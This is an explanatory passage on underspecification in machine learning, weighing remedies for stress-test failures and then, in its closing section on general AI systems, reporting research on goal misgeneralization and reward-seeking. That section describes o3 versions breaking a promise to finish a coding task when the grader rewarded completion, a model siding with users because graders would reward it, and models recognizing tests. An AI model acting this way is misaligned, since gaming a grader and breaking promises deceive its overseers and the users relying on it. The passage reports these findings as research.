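When a model fails a stress test, engineers have several options.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Select among seeds | Many fine-tuning runs and a second test | Failures that all the copies share |
| Combine several models | Several times the computation for every input | Mistakes that most of the models make |
| Add training data or constraints | Expert work to write the examples or rules | Requirements that nobody anticipated |
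| Retest after each retraining | Keeping the tests up to date | How to fix the failures it finds |

Selection works only if some copies pass, so it couldn't have fixed BERT's trouble with passives, on which all of McCoy's hundred copies failed. If a fifth of copies pass, 14 runs give a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The number of runs needed rises quickly as requirements are added, because results on different tests are nearly unrelated. If a fifth of copies pass each of four independent tests, only about one in 625 passes all four.

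Combining models can make a stress-test result worse. If three models each had the 19% accuracy that McCoy's copies averaged on swapped subjects and objects, and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right only about 9% of the time. D'Amour's team therefore suggests averaging only models that already meet the requirements. Shah's group warns that sending a case to a person whenever the models disagree may be too cautious. Methods for stabilizing fine-tuning are no substitute for checking that models meet the requirements, because researchers have tested these methods mostly on held-out scores.

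Added data and constraints address underspecification directly and should be able to fix the failures it causes without reducing held-out accuracy. The hospital model supports this, since it scored just as well on the held-out test when D'Amour's team trained it without the time of day. So does the pronoun-swapping experiment, where bias fell by 38% with almost no change in accuracy, though much of the bias remained. Developers can also impose a rule, for instance that predicted risk must never fall as a certain measurement gets worse. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses such rules, called shape constraints, to make a prostate cancer model meet clinical requirements.

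Broader constraints require much more work. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a text generator with 8 billion parameters whose predictions pass partly through concepts that people can inspect and adjust. This required building a library of over 33,000 concepts and labelling more than a trillion tokens. The model's average score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Users still have to decide which concepts the model should rely on for a given task.

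Retesting is the best first step because it takes little effort and helps engineers choose among the other remedies. If models trained from every seed fail a test, for example, engineers have to change the data or the training recipe. Every retrained model needs to be tested again, because the previous version's pass doesn't show that the new one will pass.

### General AI systems

Shah's group extends the argument to systems that pursue goals. Two versions of a model can do equally well in training but pursue different goals later, and random initial weights may help determine which version developers get. In one experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties for doing so.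 The group designed many of its examples to produce such failures, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether language models do what developers want or what the models expect a grader to reward. These look the same when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the team trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of the grader's preferences.

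One test used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a coding task, a late version broke a promise in order to finish it 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty, the rate was 9%. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

The experiment shows that good behaviour on a test can have different causes, as it can in encoders. But all the versions came from a single training run, so the experiment doesn't show that repeating the run would produce a model with the same score and different behaviour. The team also limits its claims to the kinds of task it tested. Such models may also recognize the test, a difficulty that encoders don't present. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.
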